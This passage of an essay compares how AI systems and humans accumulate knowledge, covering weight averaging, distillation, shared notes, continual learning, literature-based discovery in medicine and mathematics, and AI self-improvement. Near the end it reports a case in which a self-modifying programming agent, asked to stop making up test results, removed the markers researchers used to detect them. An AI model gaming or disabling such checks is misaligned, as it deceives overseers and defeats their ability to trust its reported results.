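Henrich's explanation is that people copy imperfectly. In the model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount *α*, but learners vary by an amount *β*, and a few do better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

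Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

A bigger group is more likely to include a lucky learner for the next generation to copy. If *α* is five times *β*, the skill survives in groups of more than about 80 people. If *α* is seven times *β*, as it might be for a skill that is harder to learn, the group needs more than about 600. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) adds a feedback loop in which better technology supports a larger population, which then invents more technology.

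The evidence for this is mixed. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports an objection that the result may depend on how the model distributes skill and on its assumption that learners strongly prefer to learn from the best practitioners. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Flights got longer over the generations only when people saw one participant's planes, perhaps because more examples overloaded their memory. The same paper cites a review of the Tasmanian finds arguing that the islanders lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things such as canoes.

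Whether or not Henrich's model explains the loss of skills in Tasmania, copying an AI's weights doesn't degrade them. The model's *α*, the average loss of skill in copying, is therefore zero, and one surviving copy can preserve a skill. But *β*, which measures how much copies vary, is also zero. All progress in the model comes from lucky variations in copying, so an AI population has to get its improvements from new learning.

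### Hinton's trillion bits

Geoffrey Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* starts from the separation of software and hardware in digital computers. The knowledge in a brain depends on the peculiarities of that brain and dies with it, so Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". A younger brain can only learn to mimic what the older one does, which he describes as "a slow and painful process". Digital weights work equally well on any suitable machine, so thousands of copies of a model can study different data and then average their weight changes.

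*Hinton*, a page of notes on one of Geoffrey Hinton's lectures, reports his estimate that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits. That is close to the linguists' figure of 117 bits for a three-second sentence. In CEOInterviews' interview clip *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits. That is ten billion times as much as a sentence carries. A person would need about 800 years to speak a trillion bits, while a single data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second can carry them in 2.5 seconds.

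### Averaging updates during training

Suppose two copies have the same weight of 0.50 somewhere in their networks. One reads a chemistry textbook and computes that the weight should rise by 0.04. The other reads court judgments and computes that it should fall by 0.02. They average the two changes and both move to 0.51. The same happens for every other weight, and then each copy takes its next piece of data. With *n* copies:

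new weight = old weight + (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*

where *d* is the change each copy wants. In the standard method all the copies compute their changes from the same starting weights, so the result is the same as if one copy had read all the data and made one combined change. Developers train nearly all large models this way, because one machine would take far too long. Hinton is therefore right that it lets chatbots learn from thousands of times more material than any one person. But it describes how a single model trains on many machines. It doesn't describe experienced workers pooling what they know.

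Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If only one copy in a thousand comes across a fact, the average divides that copy's change by a thousand. Larger steps and repetition can partly make up for this, but a lesson that one copy learned once may have almost no effect.

### How much of the trillion is information?

The amount of data that copies exchange can be far larger than the amount they have learned. Engineers normally store each change to a weight as a 16- or 32-bit number. 1-bit Adam, which Pope lists among recent advances in training, uses about one bit per weight for most of a run. Hinton's figure already reflects that much compression, since it allows one bit for each connection.

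Even one bit per weight is more than the copies need to exchange. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4 at about a trillion weights, trained on about ten trillion tokens, which leaves room to store about 3 bits per token. If the copies read 4 million tokens between exchanges, a plausible amount, the model can keep about 12 million bits from them on average. At one bit per weight, each exchange would send a trillion bits, over 80,000 times more than the learning requires.

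Reinforcement learning yields much less information. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If a checker only marks each attempt right or wrong, the attempt yields at most one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens. It yields less when the result is predictable. A problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time gives about 0.08 bits per attempt.

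Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested a consequence of this. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The lab trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, the run could provide at most 320,000 bits. Training an adapter with 3 million weights worked as well as training all 8 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, so at the same rate the model could have absorbed at most 5.3 million bits from its rewards.

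| What passes between learners | Bits | Time to speak it at 39 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, by Hinton's estimate | 100 | 3 seconds |
| All rewards in the mathematics run | 320,000 | 2.3 hours |
| All rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 38 hours |
| A 3-million-weight adapter at 16 bits each | 48 million | 2 weeks |
| One bit for each of a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 800 years |

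The rewards that turned a language model into a strong reasoner might hold no more information than a week of lectures. Lectures couldn't have replaced them, though, because nobody can turn speech into the right weight changes. An identical copy could in principle reconstruct the training from the rewards and the same random choices, but it would have to repeat all the computing. Sending it the finished weights avoids that work, which is a large advantage even when the rewards hold little information.

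The small numbers don't apply to everything a model learns. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters performed worse than full training when given more data than they could hold. Learning from trillions of tokens of text is the extreme case, and Hinton's figure of a trillion is more accurate there.

### Distillation

A developer can't average the weights of two models with different designs, because the weights don't correspond, but can use distillation instead. The developer runs the teacher model on a large set of prompts and trains the student model to give the same outputs. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can be trained to match its probability for every possible next token. Probabilities of 70 percent for "cat" and 20 percent for "kitten" give the student more information than the single word "cat" would. The developer usually gets only the text from a rival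 company's model.

This is close to how people learn, and Pope describes human culture as a kind of distillation in which each generation supplies better training data for the next. A model can produce far more examples than a human teacher, and boredom doesn't limit how many the student can learn from. But the student learns only what shows up in the answers to the chosen prompts, so if no prompt covers a rare failure, the teacher's knowledge of it isn't passed on.

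### Merging separately trained models

Developers can also let copies train separately for a long time and then combine the finished weights. This works best when the copies started from the same trained model and their weights are still similar. Networks that started from different random weights may learn to detect the same things with different units. For example, one network might detect whiskers with unit 1 and wheels with unit 2, while another does the reverse. Averaging their weights would make both units respond weakly to both features, so the merged network couldn't tell a cat from a car.

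Training on different tasks can push the same weight in opposite directions, even in copies that started out identical. If one task raises a weight by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, averaging the copies returns it to its original value and loses both changes. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay about how far AI might surpass people, accepts that AI systems can't all merge automatically, as they can be copied, but expects merging to be far easier for them than for humans.

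Adapters can make merging unnecessary. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one server can hold many adapters and use a different one for each request. A company could keep one adapter for tax law and another for chip design, and send either to all its machines within seconds. But the two skills would stay separate, which is a problem for a job that needs both.

### Shared notes and skill files

The simplest method doesn't change the model's weights. An agent writes what it learned to a file, perhaps as a list of lessons or a reusable program, and another copy reads the file before it starts work. People can read these notes and delete the bad ones, and models with completely different weights can use them.

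*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested such notes on the model Mistral Large. The model succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without any memory, and in 10.3 or 17.0 percent with its own notes, depending on how it built them. With notes built by a Sonnet model, it succeeded in 28.9 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a better author.

Notes didn't make the agent dependable. It succeeded on all four tries at 3.1 percent of tasks, both without notes and with either kind of notes it wrote itself. With the more useful kind, it kept 65 percent of its earlier successes, compared with 88 percent with the other. Written notes also have some of the limits of human writing. A copy has to find the right note, spend tokens reading it and apply it correctly, and some know-how is hard to put into words, for models as well as people.

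### Why copies at work mostly don't learn

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether it still knows it. It doesn't, because using the model doesn't change its weights. Products have since added memory files, but the model's weights usually still change only when the developer releases a new version.

Forgetting is one reason. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite something old. Researchers have known this since 1989, and they measure it by testing the model on each task twice, once just after it learned the task and once after it has learned all the others. For *K* tasks:

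backward transfer = average over the first *K* − 1 tasks of (final accuracy − accuracy just after learning)

A model that scored 70 percent on tax questions after studying them and 45 percent after later studying biology has a backward transfer of −25 points on the tax questions.

Learning from many customers brings other difficulties. If one office writes dates with the day first and another with the month first, a shared update could cause errors for both. A copy that works for a hospital sees patients' records, and if its lessons went into the shared weights, a stranger might be able to extract the records. Somebody could also deliberately teach a copy false or harmful things, and averaging would spread them to every other copy.

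Every update also produces an untested model. *Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, recommends a fixed cycle: find a gap in the model's ability, collect experience that addresses it, update the model offline, test it for safety and on old and new tasks, and release it only if it passes. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronize every hour. A developer who follows this cycle can share a lesson with every copy at once, but only after the updated model passes its tests.

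### Continual learning in 2026

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new full training run. It already works for some narrow jobs, such as predictive maintenance in factories. Factory machines generate so much sensor data that manufacturers are often unable to keep it all and repeatedly retrain their models on it. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual-learning methods on five years of maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch. Across 25 product configurations, these methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives.

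Language models have to remember a much wider range of things. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model as it learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved its financial results by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. So forgetting can happen in written instructions as well as in weights. The only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects was a form of distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as the teacher and keeps the new version close to what the previous one knew.

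That restraint also made distillation slow to replace outdated facts when the researchers gave the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Reinforcement learning replaced them best, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted it. A system that works for years needs to keep its skills while replacing outdated facts, and no method in the comparison was best at both.

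In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated a model's weights while it was in use, and replayed stored experience so that it could learn from each attempt more than once. The model forgot less and carried over more to later situations than one that only kept its experience in the prompt. This shows that the approach can work, but they tested it on only one task.

The largest test of learning at work is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 professional tasks with five levels each. In one task, an agent maintaining an older chip design identifies which later bug fixes matter, adapts and tests them, and finally writes a list of known faults for customers. The model's weights stay frozen, but the agent keeps its notes and skills throughout. With one chance to revise each failed submission, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent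 of the levels and finished 23.3 percent of the tasks.

The scoring is stricter than it looks. A submission has to satisfy every item on a checklist, often more than 25, and failing one level means that every later level in the task also counts as failed. An agent that passed 75 percent of the levels it reached would finish about 24 percent of the tasks and pass 46 percent of all levels, which is close to the actual result. The later levels are harder, so a steady 75 percent pass rate might reflect some learning. Only a comparison with the same agent after wiping its notes could show whether it does.

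### Was the human take-off a one-time switch?

Pope thinks we can't infer from human evolution how suddenly AI will advance. In his account, animals' brains learned far faster than evolution did, but nearly everything each generation learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on even a small fraction of what they learned, progress jumped. This could happen only once, and the jump was so large because so much learning had been lost before.

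Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their compute into one large model, which starts with much of human culture because it learns from human text. They train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old ones wouldn't help much, because each new model takes far more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast by doing AI research or gathering its own data.

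*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of the history. Animals already pass on some of what they learn through imitation and parental teaching, and even through the dams that beavers leave to their young. If this transmission was so valuable, it is odd that evolution did not expand it sooner. Perhaps the decisive step was a discovery, such as symbolic language, that made many others possible. If so, AI systems might make a similar discovery. As its title suggests, the essay gives better grounds for doubting Pope's account than for making any forecast.

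In a different reply, a commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that transmission was what mattered, but argues that if people gained so much from a channel as poor as language, AI systems should gain more from a better one. Even the best teachers rarely train a student to their own level, whereas a copy of an expert model is as good as the original. The author agrees that this is a real advantage, but thinks it would be easier to control than overwhelming individual intelligence, because people could use many copies while preventing them from communicating.

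Pope's argument is strongest for training, where copies already share everything. It is weaker for deployment, where a copy learns during a job and loses it all when the job ends, much like the animals in his account. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, nearly twice as many as GPT-4 is thought to have been trained on. Most of those tokens contain nothing new to the model. New information comes from outside, when a program fails or a customer corrects an answer. If each of ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages produced one bit of reliable feedback, one day's feedback would be 750 times DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total. Few messages get any feedback, and much of it would repeat old lessons, so the unused experience probably falls far short of the billionfold waste that Pope sees in evolution. It could still be very valuable to whoever first learns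 to use it safely.

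## Learning from everything written down

Copies of a model mostly lose what they learn while working, but each one starts out with knowledge from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. No hominin had an equivalent. A language model starts with a good deal of both chemistry and law, for example, while people divide such knowledge among themselves, so a problem that needs both can't be solved until a chemist and a lawyer meet and understand each other.

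### How much a model reads

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), about half was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. For a round 15 trillion tokens, a person who read 240 words a minute without ever stopping would need:

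15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 90,000 years

Newer models train on more text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes one of the newest corpora a developer has disclosed, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger one.

| Model | Training tokens | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15.6 trillion | 93,000 years |
| K2-Horizon (four of its six models) | 22 trillion | 131,000 years |
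| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 196,000 years |

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5* reports 48 trillion tokens, but that model also handles images and sound, so the number may not be comparable. Some of the text was also not written by people. Other models generated about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's tokens, including worked solutions to mathematics problems. The remaining 12 trillion would still take a person 71,000 years to read.

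A person reading eight hours a day for 60 years would cover about 3.4 billion tokens, one ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, about one for every 20 training tokens, so it can't store the whole corpus word for word. Models retain information best when it appears in many documents.

Children become competent with far less language. A child who heard speech at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day, probably more than most children hear, would have heard about 350 million tokens by the age of ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on more than 90,000 times as many. Children also learn by seeing, touching and experimenting, but a ten-year-old can learn a new game from a few minutes of explanation. Models need many more examples than people do to learn a subject, although they know about far more subjects than any person.

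### How breadth could become leverage

If science had 1,000 specialties, there would be 499,500 pairs of them, and any pair might contain two findings that are useful together. A researcher who had mastered three specialties could look for connections in three of those pairs. A model with a working knowledge of all 1,000 could look in every pair, although most would contain nothing of interest.

An AI with broad knowledge could also replace some teams of experts. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company could afford to give an AI worker "PhDs in every relevant field", because thousands of copies would share the cost of training. He expects facts to take up few of a model's weights. Even a Llama model with 7 billion weights, he notes, holds more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert. Complex skills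 and tacit knowledge seem to take up many more weights, so he expects future models to specialize in skills but share most of their facts. Patel gives only a 25 percent chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

A third use is moving methods between fields. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the mathematician Timothy Gowers distinguishes two kinds of hard problem. Some are hard for a particular mathematician only because the standard tricks for solving them belong to another field, and these may well be easy for a language model. Others are hard because no field's standard tricks are enough, so a model needs more than breadth of knowledge to solve them.

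### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The classic example of joining separate findings predates language models. In Raynaud's disease, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers narrow so much that blood can stop flowing. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, proposed that fish oil might help. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such links, describes the steps:

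1. Swanson searched the literature on Raynaud's disease and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
2. He then searched the literature on those properties of blood, looking for articles whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of these articles reported that fish oil in the diet made blood less thick and red cells more flexible.

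Each half of the argument was already in print. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge", and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that such knowledge stays hidden because researchers in each field don't know about the other. He later linked magnesium to migraine in the same way. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts that he worked by hand from article titles, so he needed a way to search both literatures and the judgment to see which shared term was worth following, but he didn't need to remember everything in them.

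Reading could produce only a hypothesis, which then had to be tested on patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 people took either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold stopped the blood flow in a finger rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. The trial was small, but it supports Swanson's idea for patients with no underlying disease.

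### Patel's question

If a person working from titles could do this, a model that has read both literatures ought to do it constantly. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes an interview in which Patel asked why models, which had "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized", hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, for example, that two different things caused the same symptom, and would see a possible cure in that.

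Alex Tabarrok, the economist who wrote the post, had joked in 2023 that models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but by February 2025 he was less sure. Gwern Branwen's essay *AI daydreaming* took the joke's idea further, proposing that models use idle time to combine ideas from memory and keep the promising combinations.

Asking a model about every pair of concepts would be expensive. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, a model would write 500 trillion tokens, nearly a month of OpenAI's estimated output in 2025. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million tokens, the search would cost $7.5 billion, and somebody would then have to sort the few good ideas from the rest. A model could skip most pairs if it could judge which were promising, but knowing the facts doesn't automatically give it that judgment.

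### Forgotten solutions

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence on Patel's question, because experts or software can check an answer without running an experiment. Much of this evidence concerns the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. "Open" on this site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

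In 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two of Bubeck's co-authors, gave GPT-5 every problem the site listed as open and told it to search the internet for a solution. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more. At the end of October 2025, the site still listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open.

The successes show how broad knowledge can help a search. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer, and GPT-5 Pro found the right one on its first attempt from a screenshot. The solution to problem 515 was in a paper that never mentions Erdős and uses the vocabulary of a different branch of analysis. The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the supporting work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. The published result for problem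 750 addressed a slightly different question, and GPT-5 supplied the short missing step.

The models combined broad knowledge with web search and a little reasoning. They recognized an idea expressed in unfamiliar words, while an ordinary search engine would have needed the right phrase to find it.

A larger trial shows how easily people can mistake recall for discovery. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems in December 2025. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians were able to give a definite grade to 200 of them:

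| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new, at least in part | 4 |

In five of the nine literature cases, the agent located the published solution. In the other four, it worked out an answer that people later found in print. The count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell to four as the team and outside experts found earlier sources. The team judged that none of these four new solutions would make a research paper by itself.

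Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without identifying the source. Bubeck and colleagues describe two computer scientists who asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory. After several wrong attempts, it produced an elegant proof. The scientists later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they asked about the problem again in a new session, GPT-5 Pro found the source.

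### What changed in 2026

Recall became a less plausible explanation as the results got stronger. In January 2026, AI systems solved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem recognized as solved by AI alone, with no earlier solution found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem minor and says it was solved with known methods. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that, by the end of June, a volunteer-run wiki had 118 entries in which people played no significant part. For 57 of these, nobody had identified a comparable result in the literature. The other 61 built on published work or turned out to resemble it.

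On 1 August OpenAI released results from its model Astra on ten significant open problems, all with proofs checked by the software Lean. The results included the existence of non-sofic groups, a type of infinite group that mathematicians had long been unable to find or rule out, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). Another OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, according to *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026).

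Gowers wrote in November 2025 that a language model was not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, reports that he called one of OpenAI's 2026 results a milestone in AI-assisted mathematics. The premise of Patel's question is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics.

Better reasoning, and more time to reason, probably explain AI models' recent discoveries better than broader knowledge does. Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, and the training corpora that developers have disclosed since then are only about one and a half to three times as large. In the same period, models went from making no notable discoveries to solving famous problems.

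An experiment by Sébastien Bubeck, then at OpenAI, gives similar evidence. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent optimization paper, which proved that a certain curve is smooth and convex whenever the step size is at most 1/*L*, where *L* describes the function being optimized. A second version had since raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, the best possible. In under 18 minutes and without searching the web, GPT-5 Pro proved the result for step sizes up to 1.5/*L*. The model can't simply have recalled the answer, because the question was too new to be in its training data and its proof differed from the published one. OpenAI's internal models, which could spend hours on a problem, derived 1.75/*L* without seeing the paper.

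Some other discoveries depended more on search. In FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, a language model wrote many candidate programs and an automatic evaluator scored them. The system found new solutions to a problem in combinatorics, but *Quo Vadis?* notes that such methods rely heavily on computational exploration. Even a model with narrow knowledge could benefit from an evaluator that reliably rejects its mistakes.

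Patel's own example was medical, and the evidence in medicine is thinner. The closest case in Bubeck and colleagues' collection comes from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who showed GPT-5 Pro a figure from an old immune-cell experiment whose results his laboratory had never fully explained. The model suggested a mechanism he found convincing. It also predicted that briefly exposing cells to a sugar-like compound during preparation would make them better at killing cancer cells, which matched his laboratory's unpublished results. This is the kind of connection Patel had in mind, but it is one researcher's account and includes no count of how often similar predictions fail.

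### Old ciphers and hard diagnoses

In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers. According to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (October 2026), the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped crack most of the list since mid-September.

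Breadth helps here because a solver may need to know old spelling, military history and the habits of cipher clerks, and few people know all three. But earlier models had also been trained on text about these subjects, and the ciphers stayed unsolved. The sudden run of successes suggests that earlier models lacked the ability to test guesses for hours. Ciphers also suit this method because a wrong key usually produces gibberish, so the solver can tell when a guess has failed.

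Medicine is a more direct test of breadth, since a patient's illness may belong to any specialty. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
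| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83 percent | 36 percent |
| More typical emergency cases | 80 percent | 47 percent |

The gap was wider on the very hard cases (47 points against 33), as one would expect if knowing about many rare diseases was part of the advantage. The physicians could use reference materials on those cases, but they still had to think of the right disease to look up. Choosing good questions and tests takes reasoning as well as knowledge. A comparison with a team of specialists would show more clearly how much of the gap came from breadth. Simulated cases also leave out a difficult part of a doctor's job, noticing things about a patient that nobody has put into words.

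### What the text leaves out

Most tacit knowledge never gets into a corpus. Other knowledge is easy to state but too local for anyone to publish, such as which valve in a factory sticks in cold weather or which manager actually approves a purchase.

The text also contains errors. Feng and colleagues found that Erdős had misstated problem 75 in one of his papers and that the website had copied his wording accurately. Aletheia solved the problem as written, not the one he meant. Model-written text may make the record worse. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and template-based pages out of its corpus because training on too many of them can degrade a model.

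Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even a complete and accurate record would not be enough, because people and models both get good at things by practising them, and text about most tasks consists of descriptions and advice. Programming is an exception because the code people leave behind is the work itself. Nothing comparable exists for negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company. Reed argues that training on text about such tasks is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games, which would also help explain why models perform so unevenly at work.

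One reply is that future models will learn from far fewer examples. Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are no relevant examples at all. Another is that developers could simulate the practice. Here Reed has two objections:

- **A simulation needs a reliable score.** On a well-known programming test, automatic graders accept many solutions that the people who maintain the software would not. Reed puts the share at almost half. A model that trains against a flawed score learns to satisfy the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.
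- **Some information doesn't exist yet.** Nobody can know exactly what customers will pay for a new product until the customers choose, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy.

Reed concludes that AI systems shut inside a data centre could not make themselves superhuman at most things, however good they became at AI research. They would first have to work throughout the economy.

The argument is strong for jobs in which success depends on how people react, but weaker where a computer can supply both the practice and the score. One of Reed's examples is the card game Dominion, which Claude could discuss much better than it could play. But Dominion has fixed rules, so a developer could let copies play millions of games against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess this way, without studying human games. The lack of a written record matters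 much less when practice is this easy to get. Reed also underrates how much a broad background can shorten practice. A person who has read widely about negotiation still needs experience, but probably less than someone who has read nothing.

AI systems can therefore fill some of these gaps by themselves and need people's help with others:

| Missing from the text | What AI can gather for itself | What it needs from outside |
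|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Records of its own work on computers | Sensors, robots and access to skilled people |
| Local facts | Public data and whatever it can find online | Private files, and answers from people on the spot |
| Corrections to errors | Contradictions between sources, and flaws in proofs | New experiments, and the intentions of authors |
| Skill from practice | Practice at mathematics, much programming, and games with fixed rules | Customers, patients and opponents who react |

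The right-hand column is a smaller obstacle for systems already in wide use. An agent working inside a company can read its files, ask its staff questions and see which suggestions they reject. If developers can train on that experience, every copy benefits. But customers may refuse to share their data, and some results take a long time to arrive. Copies advising a thousand new restaurants at once would still have to wait years to learn which survived.

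## AI that redesigns AI

No hominin could redesign its own brain, but an AI model can change a training program, run it, and measure whether the new model does better, all inside a data centre. AI research is therefore one of the jobs for which a computer can provide much of the practice and scoring. If such changes make later models better at AI research, progress could accelerate.

### Selection and design

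Natural selection changes brains only through genes, which is slow. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving children. It has only about a 2 percent chance of lasting, because bad luck usually wipes out a new mutation while few people carry it. If it does last, it spreads through a population of *N* people in roughly (2/*s*) × ln(2*N*) generations, where *s* is the advantage. For *s* = 0.01 and *N* = 10,000:

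200 × ln(20,000) ≈ 2,000 generations

At 25 years a generation, that is about 50,000 years. Many mutations can spread at once, so evolution can make more than one improvement in that time. But selection can't favour a change for a benefit that won't appear until three more changes have happened.

Engineers can plan several changes together, borrow an idea from an unrelated system, and return to an earlier version when an experiment fails. Once a change works, every copy of the next model can have it. Natural selection has the advantage of testing each brain in the world where it has to work, while engineers mostly test models on benchmarks, standard sets of problems that can be a poor guide to real work.

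"Self-improvement" can refer to four different kinds of change:

| Kind of change | What changes | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Editing its own weights | The weights of an existing model | Rewiring one's own brain |
| Changing its tools and prompts | The software and instructions around an unchanged model | Writing a checklist or making a better instrument |
| Improving training methods | The algorithms, data and code that produce models | Improving schools |
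| Building a successor | A new model with new weights | Designing a child's brain |

People have been improving tools and teaching for as long as they have had cumulative culture. AI developers can redesign the learner as well.

### Editing weights

Software can easily change a model's weights, but it is hard to know which ones to change. A programmer can find the line of a program that calculates sales tax, but in a neural network many skills share the same weights, so a change that improves the model's knowledge of tax law might damage its French.

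A model also has no special insight into its own weights, just as people can't count their synapses by thinking about them. Reading a trillion weights at one token each would take a model about eight months at GPT-5.6 Sol's reading speed of 47,000 tokens a second, and it still wouldn't reveal what the weights do.

Researchers can make some small changes to a model by editing its weights directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found weights that a model uses to recall a fact, and changed them so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Nobody has a comparable method for making a model better at research.

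A model that changes its own weights normally does so through training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SEAL. A model with 7 billion weights reads a passage and writes study notes, such as a list of things that follow from it. Training on the notes changes the model's weights, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model learns to write more notes like them.

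| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | 33.5 percent |
| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write better ones | 39.7 percent |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 percent |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of learning | 47.0 percent |

A small model learned to write study material that was as useful to it as material written by a much stronger model. But it chose only what to study, and an ordinary training algorithm determined how each weight changed. Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, and the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. CLaaS, which learns while in use, also changes its weights through training.

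### Changing tools and prompts

An agent relies on ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, opens files for it and runs its programs. People and models can both read that software, so it is much easier to redesign than the weights.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with a simple programming agent and kept the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unchanged. At each step, the system picked an agent from an archive, examined a task that agent had failed, and had it rewrite part of its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit programs. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start. On a second test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

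The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. The archive also kept agents that scored worse than their parents, and the best agent descended from some of them. The results were worse when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version.

When the researchers asked one agent to stop making up results for tests it had never run, it cheated by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results. Goodhart's law applies here too, and a smarter system would probably find more ways to exploit its score. Better tools can also improve the performance of an unchanged model only up to a point.

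### Improving training methods

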